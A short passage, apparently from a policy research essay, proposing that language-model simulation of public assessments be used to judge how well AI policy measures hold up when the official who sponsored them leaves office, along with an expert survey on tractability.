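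*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) suggests a cheap way to fill this gap. Members of the public assess short written scenarios and possible responses, and language models then extend the assessment to many more. Researchers could run each scenario twice, once with the measure's sponsor in office and once with a plausible successor. The models might not predict well how a successor would behave, so it would be sensible to test them first on past handovers, such as those of July 2024 and January 2025.

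A future survey could put the same question to human experts by asking who would have to push for each goal, how likely adoption would be without that person, and how much of the measure would still be working three years after they left. The answers would be rough, but they might show that two goals that now both score 3 for tractability have very different prospects.
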